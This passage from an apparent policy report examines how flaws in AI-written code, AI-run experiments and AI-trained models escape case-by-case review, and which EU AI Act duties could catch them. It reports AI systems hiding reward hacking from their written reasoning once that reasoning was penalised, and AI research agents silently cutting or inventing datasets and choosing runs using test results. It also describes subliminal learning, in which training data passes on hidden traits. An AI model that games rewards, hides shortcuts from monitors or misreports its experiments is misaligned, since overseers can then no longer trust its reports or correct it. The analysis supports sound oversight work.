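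Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, studied 37,623 pull requests by five AI agents and by people. Projects reverted pull requests by OpenAI's Codex about half as often as human ones, although reverts are a poor measure of latent flaws. The odds that AI-written code contained a suspicious security pattern were 0.63 times those for human code, mainly because it had fewer passwords and other credentials written into it. This finding doesn't strictly contradict Xia and Miller, because the result depends on which patterns a scanner looks for. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds that agents' pull requests introduce bugs at rates similar to, and often lower than, those of human ones.

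### Why the studies disagree

The researchers counted different things over different periods:

| Study | What the researchers counted | Follow-up | AI-written compared with human-written code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Xia and Miller | Lines that a later fix changed | Up to 13 months | 49% higher rate |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merges that needed a later fix | 30 days | 62% higher odds |
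| Popescu and colleagues | Commits that kept all their added lines | 3 weeks | Fewer kept them all |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lines that changed for any reason | At least 5 months | 17% lower rate, counting each pull request equally |

Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, reanalyzed their own data to see how much such choices matter. They varied nine of these choices and re-ran five published designs, including Xia and Miller's, on the same code.

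How a study identifies bug fixes matters most here. One commit in Rahman and colleagues' data has the message "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow". It restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. A rule that looks for the word "fix" counts it as a bug fix, but two of the three language models they used classed it as an improvement. When they re-ran Xia and Miller's design, the hazard ratio for corrective maintenance was 0.68 with labels based mainly on keywords and 1.37 with labels from language models. Neither result was statistically significant.

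Labels from keyword rules matched human labels poorly, while labels from language models matched them about as well as two people's labels matched each other. After correcting for the models' mistakes, the researchers estimated that bug fixes make up about 24% of later changes for both AI-written and human-written code. The bug-fix shares of 35.6% and 32.5% in *Will It Survive?* are probably too high because they came from keyword rules.

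This seriously challenges Xia and Miller's result but does not refute it. Their classifier matched human labels very closely on 100 commits, so it was probably much better than simple keyword rules. The re-run also had limited statistical power. For agents that work under a developer's supervision, such as Copilot, it could reliably detect a hazard ratio for changes of all kinds only if the ratio was below 0.63 or above 1.58, so it could easily have missed a true ratio of 1.49.

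The share of code that later changes also depends on whether it is counted by line or by pull request. *Will It Survive?* gives the example of a project with 100 human pull requests. One adds 10,000 lines that somebody reformats a week later, and the other 99 add ten lines each that nobody ever changes. In that project, 91% of the human code has changed when counted by line, but only 1% when counted by pull request. In the paper's real data, a single pull request contained 41.7% of Devin's lines.

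For the same reason, comparisons between agents need to account for the size of changes. In *Beyond Bug Fixes*, Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026) ran a code checker before and after 1,210 merged bug fixes by five agents. Copilot's 106 pull requests introduced 235 issues, while Devin's 100 introduced 99. But per thousand changed lines, the agents no longer differed significantly, although Cursor's typical rate still looked higher. The study had no human comparison group, but it does suggest that an agent can look bad per pull request simply because it writes long ones. In Popescu and colleagues' sample, the median pull request changed about 60 lines for humans and 376 for Claude Code.

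Some early changes may also complete unfinished work rather than fix latent flaws. When Devin changed its own merged code, it typically did so within three days. In 14 of 20 such cases that Rahman and colleagues examined, it was continuing the original task or doing the next one in a series. A team that merges code before finishing the task will produce many early follow-ups.

On this evidence, AI-written code from 2025 and early 2026 needed anywhere from about as many fixes as human-written code to 50% more. Agents have improved since then, so these figures may be out of date.

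### Unreviewed merges and later maintenance

Xia and Miller also asked why AI-written code needed more maintenance in some projects than in others. They calculated a hazard ratio for each of 177 projects and compared the ratios with six project features. Only the share of pull requests merged without review had a clear association with the ratio. The expected ratio is 1.75 times as high in a project that reviews no pull requests as in one that reviews them all. It would be about 25% higher in a project that merges half its pull requests without review than in one that merges a tenth that way.

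This suggests that human review before the merge saves work afterwards and is more than a formality. Each ratio compares AI-written with human-written lines in the same project, so a project that constantly rewrites all its code doesn't get a high ratio for that reason alone.

But the evidence is thin. The interval runs from 1.01 to 3.04, so it barely excludes 1, which would mean no effect, and all six features together explain only 6% of the variation between projects. Xia and Miller chose the six after exploring the data, which makes a chance finding more likely. The ratio also counts all changes, not only fixes. And projects that skip review may differ in other ways, such as having less experienced maintainers. Xia and Miller say that weak testing is also linked to more maintenance, but they report a multiplier of 1.90 for the share of changes that involve tests. Taken at face value, that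 would mean more testing went with *more* maintenance, although the estimate is too uncertain to support a conclusion.

Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that merges that later needed a fix looked almost the same at merge time as those that didn't, except in the number of commits it took to finish the pull request. Within the same project, a pull request with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a later fix. In *Will It Survive?*, a file's size and recent history were better predictors of whether somebody would change it than the code itself, and a model trained on the code could barely identify which lines would be changed. If review does help, a reviewer who is short of time might look first at changes that took many attempts and at files that people often edit.

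### How long does discovery take?

*Will It Survive?* gives a median of about 40 days from merge to first modification, among lines that had changed by the end of 2025. This doesn't measure how long it takes to discover a flaw, because most modifications aren't bug fixes and the median excludes every line that nobody had changed by then.

The lender example shows that changes to code can be a poor measure of when flaws are discovered. Suppose the agent's rewrite changed forty lines, and an engineer traced the wrongful refusals to one of them after seven months. A study that followed the code for five months would record that all forty lines lasted, while one that followed it for a year would record one fix. If the engineer instead changed the scoring system to treat zeros as unknown, the faulty line would never count as corrected.

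The best data on timing come from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, because they checked that each fix repaired the earlier change. But they stopped after 30 days, and the date of a fix shows when somebody repaired a flaw, not when somebody first noticed it. The agent that wrote the code also opened 69.6% of the fixes, but the data don't show whether it found the problem itself or a person told it to repair something a user had reported.

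Liu and colleagues looked much further back, by checking which problems remain. They ran code checkers before and after 302,600 AI-written commits in 6,299 repositories and found 484,366 new issues. Of the 464,900 they could track, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the code. Age made surprisingly little difference:

| Time since the AI introduced the issue | Share still in the code |
| --- | --- |
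| Under 3 months | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 22.8% |

The share of issues that remain is about the same across age groups, but it would fall with age if developers found and repaired issues at a steady pace. This suggests that many issues disappear early and the rest tend to stay, although the age groups come from different projects and tool versions.

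Most of these issues, though, are not latent flaws like the lender's. Code smells, such as unused variables, make up 89.3% of them. They make code harder to maintain but needn't do harm, and a team may know about them and not care. Only 6.0% of the issues are correctness problems and 4.7% are security problems. An issue can also disappear because somebody rewrote the file for another reason, without noticing it. The checkers can't detect a flaw like the lender's, because putting a zero in an empty field breaks no general rule of programming. And since Liu and colleagues had no human comparison group, we can't conclude from the 22.7% that AI-written problems last unusually long.

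All these studies use public repositories, many of which have few users. About 75% of the Codex pull requests in Popescu and colleagues' sample went to projects that nobody had marked as a favourite. A flaw in a program that hardly anyone runs may never come to light. A bank's program processes thousands of applications a month, so more people run into its flaws, but those people are applicants who were refused and can't see the code. Flaws could be found faster or more slowly there than in open-source software.

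### Is the delay peculiar to AI?

Nothing in these studies suggests that late discovery is unique to AI-written code. Fixes to human-written code follow much the same pattern, with many in the first weeks and a long tail afterwards. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption library OpenSSL, came to light in April 2014, more than two years after one person had written the code and another had reviewed it. Wells Fargo also used a faulty underwriting tool for eight years.

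This weakens the claim that flaws in AI-written code are especially likely to stay hidden until after review, but it strengthens the claim that reviewing single decisions has limits for software in general. A human programmer could also have written the lender's false zero, and a loan officer who overrode one refusal would still have left it in place. A rule that covered only AI-written code would therefore miss the same flaw in code written by a person.

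Agents clearly increase the amount of code. Suppose a team merges 1,000 human-written pull requests a month. At the rate Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found for human-written code, about 23 of them would need a fix within 30 days after merging. If the team's output grows to 3.1 times that level and AI-written changes need fixes no more often than human ones, the number rises to 73. At the rate they found for AI-written merges, it rises to 114. Growth in volume therefore accounts for more of the increase than the higher fix rate does. These figures are only a rough guide, because they combine the growth that He and colleagues found at one company with fix rates from open-source projects.

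## Why are AI-run experiments and AI-designed models hard to review one output at a time?

A faulty line in a pull request is visible to the reviewer, even if they miss it. A reviewer of an experiment usually gets a conclusion, a few figures and a description of the method, but the flaw may lie in data or runs that the write-up leaves out. A newly trained AI model is even harder to review because its faults show only in its behavior, often on inputs that nobody has tried yet.

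Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some components of AI research while humans remain involved, and that the end-to-end process has not accelerated significantly. So a typical reviewer today is a person checking experiments that an agent ran on request.

### How a bad experiment gets a good result

Suppose a lender's agent trains 200 candidate scoring models over a weekend and keeps the best one. On Monday, a data analyst receives a short report that recommends that model and gives its score on past borrowers. Several common mistakes could make that score too high.

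One problem is data leakage, in which information from the test data gets into the training data. If someone borrowed from a lender twice, one loan may be in the training data and the other in the test data, and the model can then recognise the borrower instead of predicting whether the loan will go bad. Leakage can also come from a column that the lender fills in only when a loan goes bad, such as the date of the first reminder letter. A model that uses this column will do very well on past borrowers and badly on new applicants, who haven't had time to receive a reminder.

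The agent may also choose a poor metric. If 95% of past borrowers repaid, a model that predicts everybody will repay is right about 95% of them but doesn't help the lender identify who will default. The agent might choose a benchmark that happens to be easy, such as one made up of salaried employees with complete job histories, or report only its best run.

A careful analyst could spot the poor metric from the report alone by asking how many borrowers repaid. The analyst could also spot an easy test if the report describes it, but would have to know which harder tests the agent passed over. Finding leakage would normally require the code and the data. The number of runs from which the agent selected the best result may appear only in its logs.

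### Twenty runs and one result

Suppose the agent tests whether an applicant's phone bills help to predict repayment, and that in truth they don't. It uses the customary 5% threshold, so a useless change has a 5% chance of looking like a real improvement in any one run. The agent does 20 independent runs. The chance that none of them looks significant is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one does is

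1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

The agent then writes up the run that worked and makes the mistake of leaving out the other 19. An analyst could check the data, code and arithmetic of the reported run and find them all in order.

An analyst who knew about the other runs could easily correct for them. The simplest correction divides the significance threshold by the number of runs, which here gives 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The chance that a useless change passes this stricter test at least once in 20 runs is 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 4.9%. A result that would occur by chance 3% of the time is significant if it came from a single run but not if it was the best of 20, and the analyst can't tell which is the case from the result alone.

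| Runs of a useless change | Chance that at least one looks significant |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 100 | 99.4% |

These figures assume independent runs. If the agent reuses the same borrowers each time, the runs will tend to succeed or fail together, and the chance of a false success will usually be lower.

Picking the best of many models has a similar effect even without a significance test. Suppose that the lender's 200 models are all equally good and would each be right about 80% of the time. The agent tests them on 1,000 past borrowers, half of whom repaid. Chance alone will typically move a model's score by about

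√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.26 percentage points.

The best of 200 random draws usually lies about 2.75 standard deviations above the average, so the top-scoring model would score around 83.5% if the models' mistakes were independent. On new applicants, its accuracy would fall back to 80%. Models tested on the same borrowers share many of their mistakes, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't remove it.

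Human researchers have selected flattering results for as long as significance tests have existed. Agents make this much faster, since an agent can finish 20 runs in a weekend that might take a person weeks. They also make it easier to do by accident. If 20 agents each run one experiment and report it honestly, and a manager forwards only the report that found something, the chance of a false success is the same 64%, even though each agent's log would show a single, properly conducted run.

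### Testing two "AI scientists"

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, looked for these mistakes in two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, which can plan experiments, run them and write the paper. They invented a task so that it couldn't have been in the systems' training data. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles", determined whether to accept or reject it.

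To test how each system chose benchmarks, the researchers offered it 20 datasets of increasing difficulty under meaningless names and asked it to pick four. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice, although the researchers shuffled the list each time. The AI Scientist v2 chose evenly across difficulty levels when it saw only the names. When it also saw the best score so far on each dataset, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18.0% to 47.1%.

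To test for leakage, the researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the answers in the test data without telling the systems. Even a program that had worked out the exact rule could then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score would indicate a problem. Neither system peeked at the test data. But The AI Scientist v2 reported scores between 97% and 100% in four of 20 runs. It had cut the dataset down or made up a new one, and the finished papers sometimes left this out. Agent Laboratory did similar things in two of its 20 runs and didn't disclose them. A reader of a paper that left out the change would see an excellent score on what appeared to be the assigned test.

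The systems' choice of which metrics to report was more arbitrary than self-serving. Luo and colleagues defined two equally good metrics, one that gave more weight to varied shapes and one that gave more to varied colours, and designed the test data so that the two disagreed. Agent Laboratory reported only the shape metric in all 20 runs where the instructions listed it first, whether or not it made the results look better. When the colour metric came first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 often reported something other than these two metrics.

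The worst result concerned how the systems chose which run to report. The researchers took sets of five experiments from the systems' own logs and ranked them by their results on the training data and on the validation data, which researchers use to choose between models. They then swapped the test results so that the worst-ranked experiment had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the swap, but chose it 49.0% of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1% to 10%. Researchers are supposed to keep test data aside until they have chosen, because a score used to select an experiment no longer measures how it will do on new data.

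Both systems ran on models that are now old, but a stronger model wouldn't necessarily fix this last problem, because their designers gave the step that picks the winner access to test results. Fixing that requires changing the system.

### What the checker gets to see

Luo and colleagues also measured how much the logs and code help a checker find mistakes. For each kind of mistake, they assembled 200 research projects, half with the mistake and half without, and asked Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to identify which projects had it. The model judged each project once from the paper alone and once with the logs and code added. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

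| Mistake | Correct from the paper alone | Correct with logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Convenient benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best run | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The checker did no better than chance when given only the papers. This is close to a direct test of reviewing one output at a time, and that kind of review did poorly.

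The checker was a language model from 2025, and human reviewers or today's models might do better. Some mistakes were rare in the systems' own work, so the researchers planted them by hand, and these may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. But part of the result doesn't depend on the checker's ability, because if a paper omits 19 failed runs, even the best reader can only suspect that they exist.

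The checker still made mistakes when it had the logs and code. It caught 78.3% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30.0% of the sound ones. If 20 of a company's 100 projects were flawed, the checker would flag about 16 of those and 24 of the other 80. About 60% of its alarms would be false, and somebody would have to review all 40 flagged projects.

The finding also favours AI-run research in one respect. An agent can record every command it runs and every result it discards, while human researchers seldom keep such complete notes. An AI-run experiment may therefore be easier to audit than a human one, if the agent's records are complete and the reviewer gets them. A duty to let someone approve or reject the final report does not ensure that the records are complete or that the reviewer gets them.

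### Newer agents and their first attempts

Agents have become much more capable since Luo and colleagues' tests, but they are still uneven at research. The research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch graded the results by the standard it applies to its staff, and the leading models met about 65% of the criteria in October (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

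In November, Epoch published results for six models, including the newer Claude Fable 5.2 from Anthropic and GPT-6.2 Astra from OpenAI. These two lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, but none of the six met the employee standard. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that on research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the key findings.

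An agent that stops at its first result avoids the problem of reporting the best of 20, but it hasn't checked whether the result holds with different data or a slightly different method. A reviewer who reads the finished report may be unable to tell whether a result survived ten attempts to break it or was never tested that way.

Hong also found that the models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a reason not to have an agent judge its own experiments, although another model, or the same one with better instructions, might judge them well.

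Epoch has also tested whether agents can invent a training method. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), subtitled "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise", describes an evaluation in which agents tried to match the gains from a technique in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, has a model teach itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents' best efforts achieved 15% of its gains, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time.

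Epoch could judge how good the agents' results were because it knew how much improvement the human-made technique had achieved. A reviewer in ordinary research has no such comparison. Even if an agent accurately reports that its method improves a model by two points, the reviewer won't know that a better method would have gained thirteen.

Reviewers may need to check even an honestly named benchmark. Epoch examined eight benchmarks in October 2026 and, according to Mantell and Stewart, verified one, found three flawed and lacked enough information to judge the other four. Eight benchmarks are far too few to estimate a general failure rate, but someone reviewing a single score rarely has time to examine the benchmark behind it.

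### A penalty in the wrong place

An experiment at least ends in a report that someone can reject. Designing a model means choosing its training data, its rewards and penalties, and many other settings. A mistake in any of these affects the model's behaviour, which no one can observe until the company has paid for the training. Blocking one bad answer doesn't change the model that produced it, much as the lender's program kept entering zeros after the loan officer approved one applicant.

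In October 2026, Google published a case involving reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training by taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. For instance, a model asked to write a program might write one that only prints the answers the tests expect. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a model that plans a shortcut often mentions it there, which gives people a chance to notice.

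In the run that Google described, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to this written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any model that Google released. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) use the case to explain why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The details come from a passage of Google's safety report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

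Penalizing a model for shortcuts revealed in its reasoning could backfire, because training makes whatever earns a higher score more common. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by taking them without mentioning them, and the second way keeps the reward that the shortcuts earn.

Over the run, words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took silently rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

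To see what these figures mean together, suppose that the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and that the 26% rise applies to their number:

| | Start | End |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All shortcuts | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |
| Silent | 112 | 459 |

Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, but a reviewer who judged the run by searching the reasoning for suspicious words would have seen a 61% fall and thought the penalty was working.

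Google's researchers found the pattern by comparing the beginning and end of an existing training run. They also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning. Mentions of hacking were about as frequent at the end of that run as at the start, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the decline in the first run. But this compares only two small runs, and the effect could be much larger or smaller in a larger model.

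Reviewing answers one at a time would have been a poor way to discover the misplaced penalty. A reviewer might have caught a silent shortcut by studying the solution, but nothing in the answer would have pointed to the penalty. Silent shortcuts also occurred before the penalty could have had any effect. The evidence was the change in their share, and measuring that takes many answers from different stages of training and another run for comparison.

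The case shows how a recipe can go wrong whether a person or an agent writes it. The mistake could be as small as sending the scoring program the model's whole output instead of only the final answer. If a coding agent made that change in a pull request, a reviewer could catch it before training began, when it would be by far the easiest to fix, but only if the reviewer knew why it matters which part of the output the program scores.

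### Training data that looks harmless

In the Google case, the recipe contained a mistake that an expert could have recognised. But research on "subliminal learning" shows that training data can pass on an unwanted trait even when no single item in it looks wrong.

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model, the "teacher", to love owls. They had it continue lists of numbers and discarded any output that contained anything other than correctly formatted numbers. They then trained a "student", a copy of the same original model without the instruction, on the remaining lists. The student named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

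The researchers got similar results with other animals, and when they replaced the numbers with computer code or written-out mathematical reasoning. In a more worrying version, the teacher had picked up harmful attitudes from training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still gave harmful answers to nearly 10% of some neutral questions. Students trained on numbers from ordinary teachers almost never did.

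Reviewing the data item by item didn't help. The researchers asked language models to look for the hidden trait, but the models could not reliably find it. A model also didn't pick up the trait when it saw the lists in a prompt without being trained on them.

There is a mathematical reason to expect something like this. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, and that a small change *a* to these parameters gives the teacher its trait. For any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about *Ja*, where *J* is a table (a matrix) that records how much each part of the output moves when each parameter moves. When the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change by

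*b* = *ηJᵀJa*,

where *η* is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To see whether *b* points in the same general direction as *a*, we multiply the two together:

*a* · *b* = *η*|*Ja*|² ≥ 0.

A square is never negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change, and it usually moves the student some way towards it. This holds for any input. The lists of numbers don't have to contain anything about owls, because copying the teacher on any task tends to make the student more like it in general.

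By the same argument, the effect should stop if the student starts with different parameters, because its table *J* is then different and *a* · *b* can be negative. Cloud and colleagues found that traits generally failed to pass between unrelated models, and that they did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly started from the same parameters. The derivation makes this result plausible but doesn't fully explain it, because it covers one small step with access to the teacher's full output, whereas the experiments used many steps and only the text that the teacher happened to produce.

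Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, reproduced the effect in open-weight models and found it fragile. It depended mostly on a small number of places in the text where teachers with different preferences would have written something different. When the researchers excluded these places from training, the trait mostly failed to transfer. Small changes, such as rewording the prompts, also usually suppressed the effect.

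AI models probably don't often go wrong this way by accident, but the main condition is easy to meet because AI companies often train models on text from other models in the same family. The experiment is an extreme case for human oversight. A reviewer could check every one of thousands of lists, correctly find nothing objectionable in any of them, and still approve a dataset that changes the model's behaviour. Knowing which model wrote the lists and testing the student after training would be more useful.

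### Results that a machine can check completely

Some research outputs have none of these problems. In November 2026, Anthropic said that its AI had built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). Andrew Wiles's 1990s proof ran to more than 100 pages, and reviewers found a serious gap in the first version.

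A machine-checkable proof has every step written in a formal language. A proof checker, which is a fairly small program, accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or whether anyone finds it convincing.

A formal proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion, so a reviewer doesn't need to know how it was found. If an AI fails 19 times and finds a valid proof on the twentieth attempt, the proof is as good as if it had come first. The evidence from an experiment, however, depends on how the researcher arrived at it, including runs and choices left out of the final report. If 19 runs fail and the twentieth is significant at the 5% level, that one result is what we'd expect from chance.

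A proof also covers every case, so Fermat's Last Theorem holds even for numbers nobody has tried. The lender's test on 1,000 past borrowers supports only a guess about future ones, who may behave differently in a recession.

Other results share these advantages without any formal language. In 1966, Lander and Parkin used a computer to disprove a conjecture by the mathematician Leonhard Euler, by finding that

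27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Anyone with a calculator can confirm that both sides equal 61,917,364,224, no matter how many combinations the computer tried before it found this one.

When a machine checks a proof, a person still has to check that the formal statement matches what its author meant, because the software can't. If somebody accidentally wrote "*n* is a multiple of 4" instead of "*n* is greater than 2", the software would accept a correct proof of a far easier theorem. A mathematician can catch this mistake by comparing the statement, which is normally much shorter than the proof, with the one in a textbook. This task suits a human reviewer very well because the reviewer has one distinct thing to read, can see the flaw in it, and can reject it before anyone relies on the result.

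Programmers can use the same method on some software. If the lender wrote a formal rule that a blank job history must remain "unknown", a proof checker could reject any program that entered a zero, even if only one applicant in 10,000 left the field blank. But somebody would first have to think of writing that rule. No proof could establish whether phone bills help to predict repayment, because that depends on what borrowers do.

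## Which duties could catch flaws that appear later?

A formal rule about blank job histories protects a lender only if the lender has thought to write one. Process-level duties could do more, because they require a company to test, record and monitor its system whether or not anyone suspects a flaw. The AI Act imposes several such duties for high-risk systems. Article 9 covers risk management, Article 12 logs, Article 15 accuracy and robustness, Article 17 quality management, Article 72 monitoring after release, and Article 73 serious incidents.

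Most of these duties bind the provider, which in the lender example is the company that sold the scoring system. But the lender itself maintains the program that produces the false zeros, so a duty helps only if it covers that program or its effects.

### Testing before release

Under Article 9, the provider must manage risks throughout the system's life. It must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, take measures against them, and update its analysis with monitoring data. It must also test the system before release, using metrics and thresholds set beforehand.

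Those tests would have found nothing wrong, because the lender's program still wrote "unknown" when the provider ran them, and the scoring system hasn't changed since. A duty to address foreseeable risks has a better chance of catching the flaw. Any company that sells scoring software knows customers will sometimes give it bad data, so it could test what happens when a column fills with zeros. It could then have the system refuse to score an applicant who is listed as never having worked but reports a current salary.

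Article 15 supports this, because it requires resilience to errors and faults. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) lists changes in data collection among the things that can disrupt a model. Its example is a hospital with a new X-ray machine, where the images look different although the patients are the same. The lender's rewrite had a similar effect on application forms.

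But Article 15 requires only an "appropriate" level of robustness. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but that figure is unlikely to reveal the flaw. Forty wrong refusals among 10,000 applications would lower accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. They might not lower it at all, because a lender learns whether a score was right only when a borrower repays or defaults. The 40 people don't get loans, so they are left out of the calculation.

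Article 17 comes closest to regulating changes to code. It requires the provider to have written procedures for managing modifications, testing before, during and after development, and handling data. If the provider's own coding agent had put the zero into the scoring system, these procedures would have applied, and a good one would have required comparing the old and new versions' output. But the article leaves the details to the provider, and it doesn't apply to the lender's program.

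If the lender were a bank that had built its own scoring system, it would be a provider. But Article 17 treats most of the quality-management duty as met if the bank follows the internal governance rules in EU financial services law. The bank would still have separate duties for risk management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. Banking rules would therefore mainly determine whether the bank must compare outputs after a rewrite.

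Article 9's requirement to set metrics beforehand is the most useful one for AI-run experiments. A provider whose agent trains 200 scoring models can't choose the metric after seeing which one makes the winning model look best. But the article doesn't limit how many models the agent may try or require new data for the final test, so the best-scoring of 200 equally good models could still look 3.5 points better than it is.

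### Counting refusals in the right group

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, under a written plan. This could catch the lender's flaw, because the monitoring continues after the rewrite. But the lender has most of the data, and the article's wording is only that deployers "may" provide them.

Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers too must monitor how the system operates and tell the provider about risks. Financial institutions again get special treatment. According to the article's text on the legal website Springlex, they are considered to meet the monitoring duty if they follow the governance rules in financial services law.

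Whoever does the monitoring will find the flaw only by counting the right thing. The lender normally refuses 80 of the 400 monthly applicants who lack a job history. After the rewrite it refuses 120. If each of the 400 normally has a 20% chance of refusal, chance alone typically moves the monthly figure by

√(400 × 0.2 × 0.8) = 8.

The rise of 40 is five standard deviations. Chance would produce a rise that large in only about one month in a million, so anyone who tracked this group would see the problem in the first month. The same 40 people would not stand out from the normal variation in total refusals.

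Waiting slowly makes the extra refusals easier to distinguish from chance, because after *n* months they have grown *n*-fold while the typical chance variation has grown only √*n*-fold. The table shows how long each count would take to reach five standard deviations.

| What the lender counts | Normal refusals a month | After the rewrite | Standard deviation | Months needed | Wrongful refusals by then |
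| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants without a job history | 80 | 120 | 8 | 1 | 40 |
| All applicants | 3,000 | 3,040 | 46 | 33 | 1,320 |

Even the better count comes too late for the first people affected. If only 40 applicants a month lacked a job history, the lender would wrongly refuse four of them a month and need ten months to reach the same level of certainty. The total would again be 40 wrongful refusals, because that certainty requires about 400 cases from the group, however long they take to arrive.

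The lender also doesn't know in advance which group to watch. Suppose it tracks 200 groups of this size. If it investigates every rise of two standard deviations, it will get about five false alarms a month, and staff may soon ignore them. If it waits for a rise of four standard deviations, it can expect one false alarm in about five years, and the zeros would still set off the alarm in the first month about 80% of the time. So a computer can watch many groups with few false alarms and still be likely to catch this flaw quickly, provided somebody has made "no job history" one of the groups.

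Article 72 doesn't specify which groups to monitor, but it requires the Commission to publish guidance and a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties start for stand-alone systems. If the template required outcomes to be broken down by missing information, it would cover the lender's case with little extra work. Without that requirement, a provider could track only overall accuracy and total refusals and still plausibly claim to have a plan.

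The article also requires an analysis of the system's interaction with other AI systems, where relevant. That wouldn't obviously cover the lender's program, which is ordinary software even though an AI wrote it.

### Logs, changelogs and incident reports

Once somebody has noticed 120 refusals instead of 80, good records can make the cause much easier to find. High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, the logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and support monitoring. At the lender, they could show that the number of zeros rose from 100 to 500 a month on the day of the rewrite.

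But these logs come from the scoring system, so they would contain the zero, not the blank field on the application form or the changed line in the lender's program. An engineer would also need the original forms and the program's version history.

Deployers must keep the logs for at least six months, which may be too short. With case-by-case review alone, the chance of discovery passed 50% only in month seven. By the end of that month, a lender that kept its logs for exactly six months would have deleted all the logs from before the rewrite. Every remaining month would contain about 500 zeros, so the number would look steady.

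The Colorado General Assembly's 2026 act requires developers and deployers to keep records for at least three years. A deployer's period starts with the decision about the applicant, and a developer's starts when it creates the record. The records may include version identifiers and changelogs, although a deployer arguably doesn't have to keep them. An engineer with both could see that refusals rose with a particular version and read what had changed in it.

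But nobody has to look at these records. The developer must give the lender instructions for monitoring the system where applicable, but the act doesn't require the lender to compare outcomes between groups. The repealed impact assessments might have led it to do so. Three years is also short for flaws that take the longest to appear. Wells Fargo's underwriting tool made its error for eight years. A rule like Colorado's would have let the tool's developer delete a March 2010 changelog entry in 2013, five years before the error ended.

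Incident reports come later still. Under Article 73, a provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it, or sooner in the most serious cases. It must then investigate and correct the problem. Until it has told the authority, the provider may not alter the system in ways that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This rule makes sense for latent flaws because a hurried repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

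But the deadline starts only when someone becomes aware of the incident, so the duty can't help anyone discover a flaw. The lender's zeros may not count as a serious incident either. The definition in Springlex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights. A wrongly refused loan would probably qualify only under the last category, for example if blank job histories were much more common among women and the refusals amounted to unlawful discrimination.

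| Duty | What it could reveal at the lender | When | Who would learn of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk management (Article 9) | That the scoring system handles false zeros badly | Before sale, if the provider tests for bad data | Provider |
| Logs (Article 12) | A jump in zeros | From the day of the rewrite, if someone looks | Lender, and the provider if it gets the logs |
| Accuracy and robustness (Article 15) | Probably nothing through accuracy figures; an implausible input if the system checks for one | When the application arrives | Lender |
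| Quality management (Article 17) | A changed output, but only if the provider made the change | Before release | Provider |
| Monitoring (Article 72) | 40 extra refusals in a group of 400 | First month, if someone tracks the group | Provider, if the lender shares data |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Nothing new to the company that reports | After discovery | Market surveillance authority |
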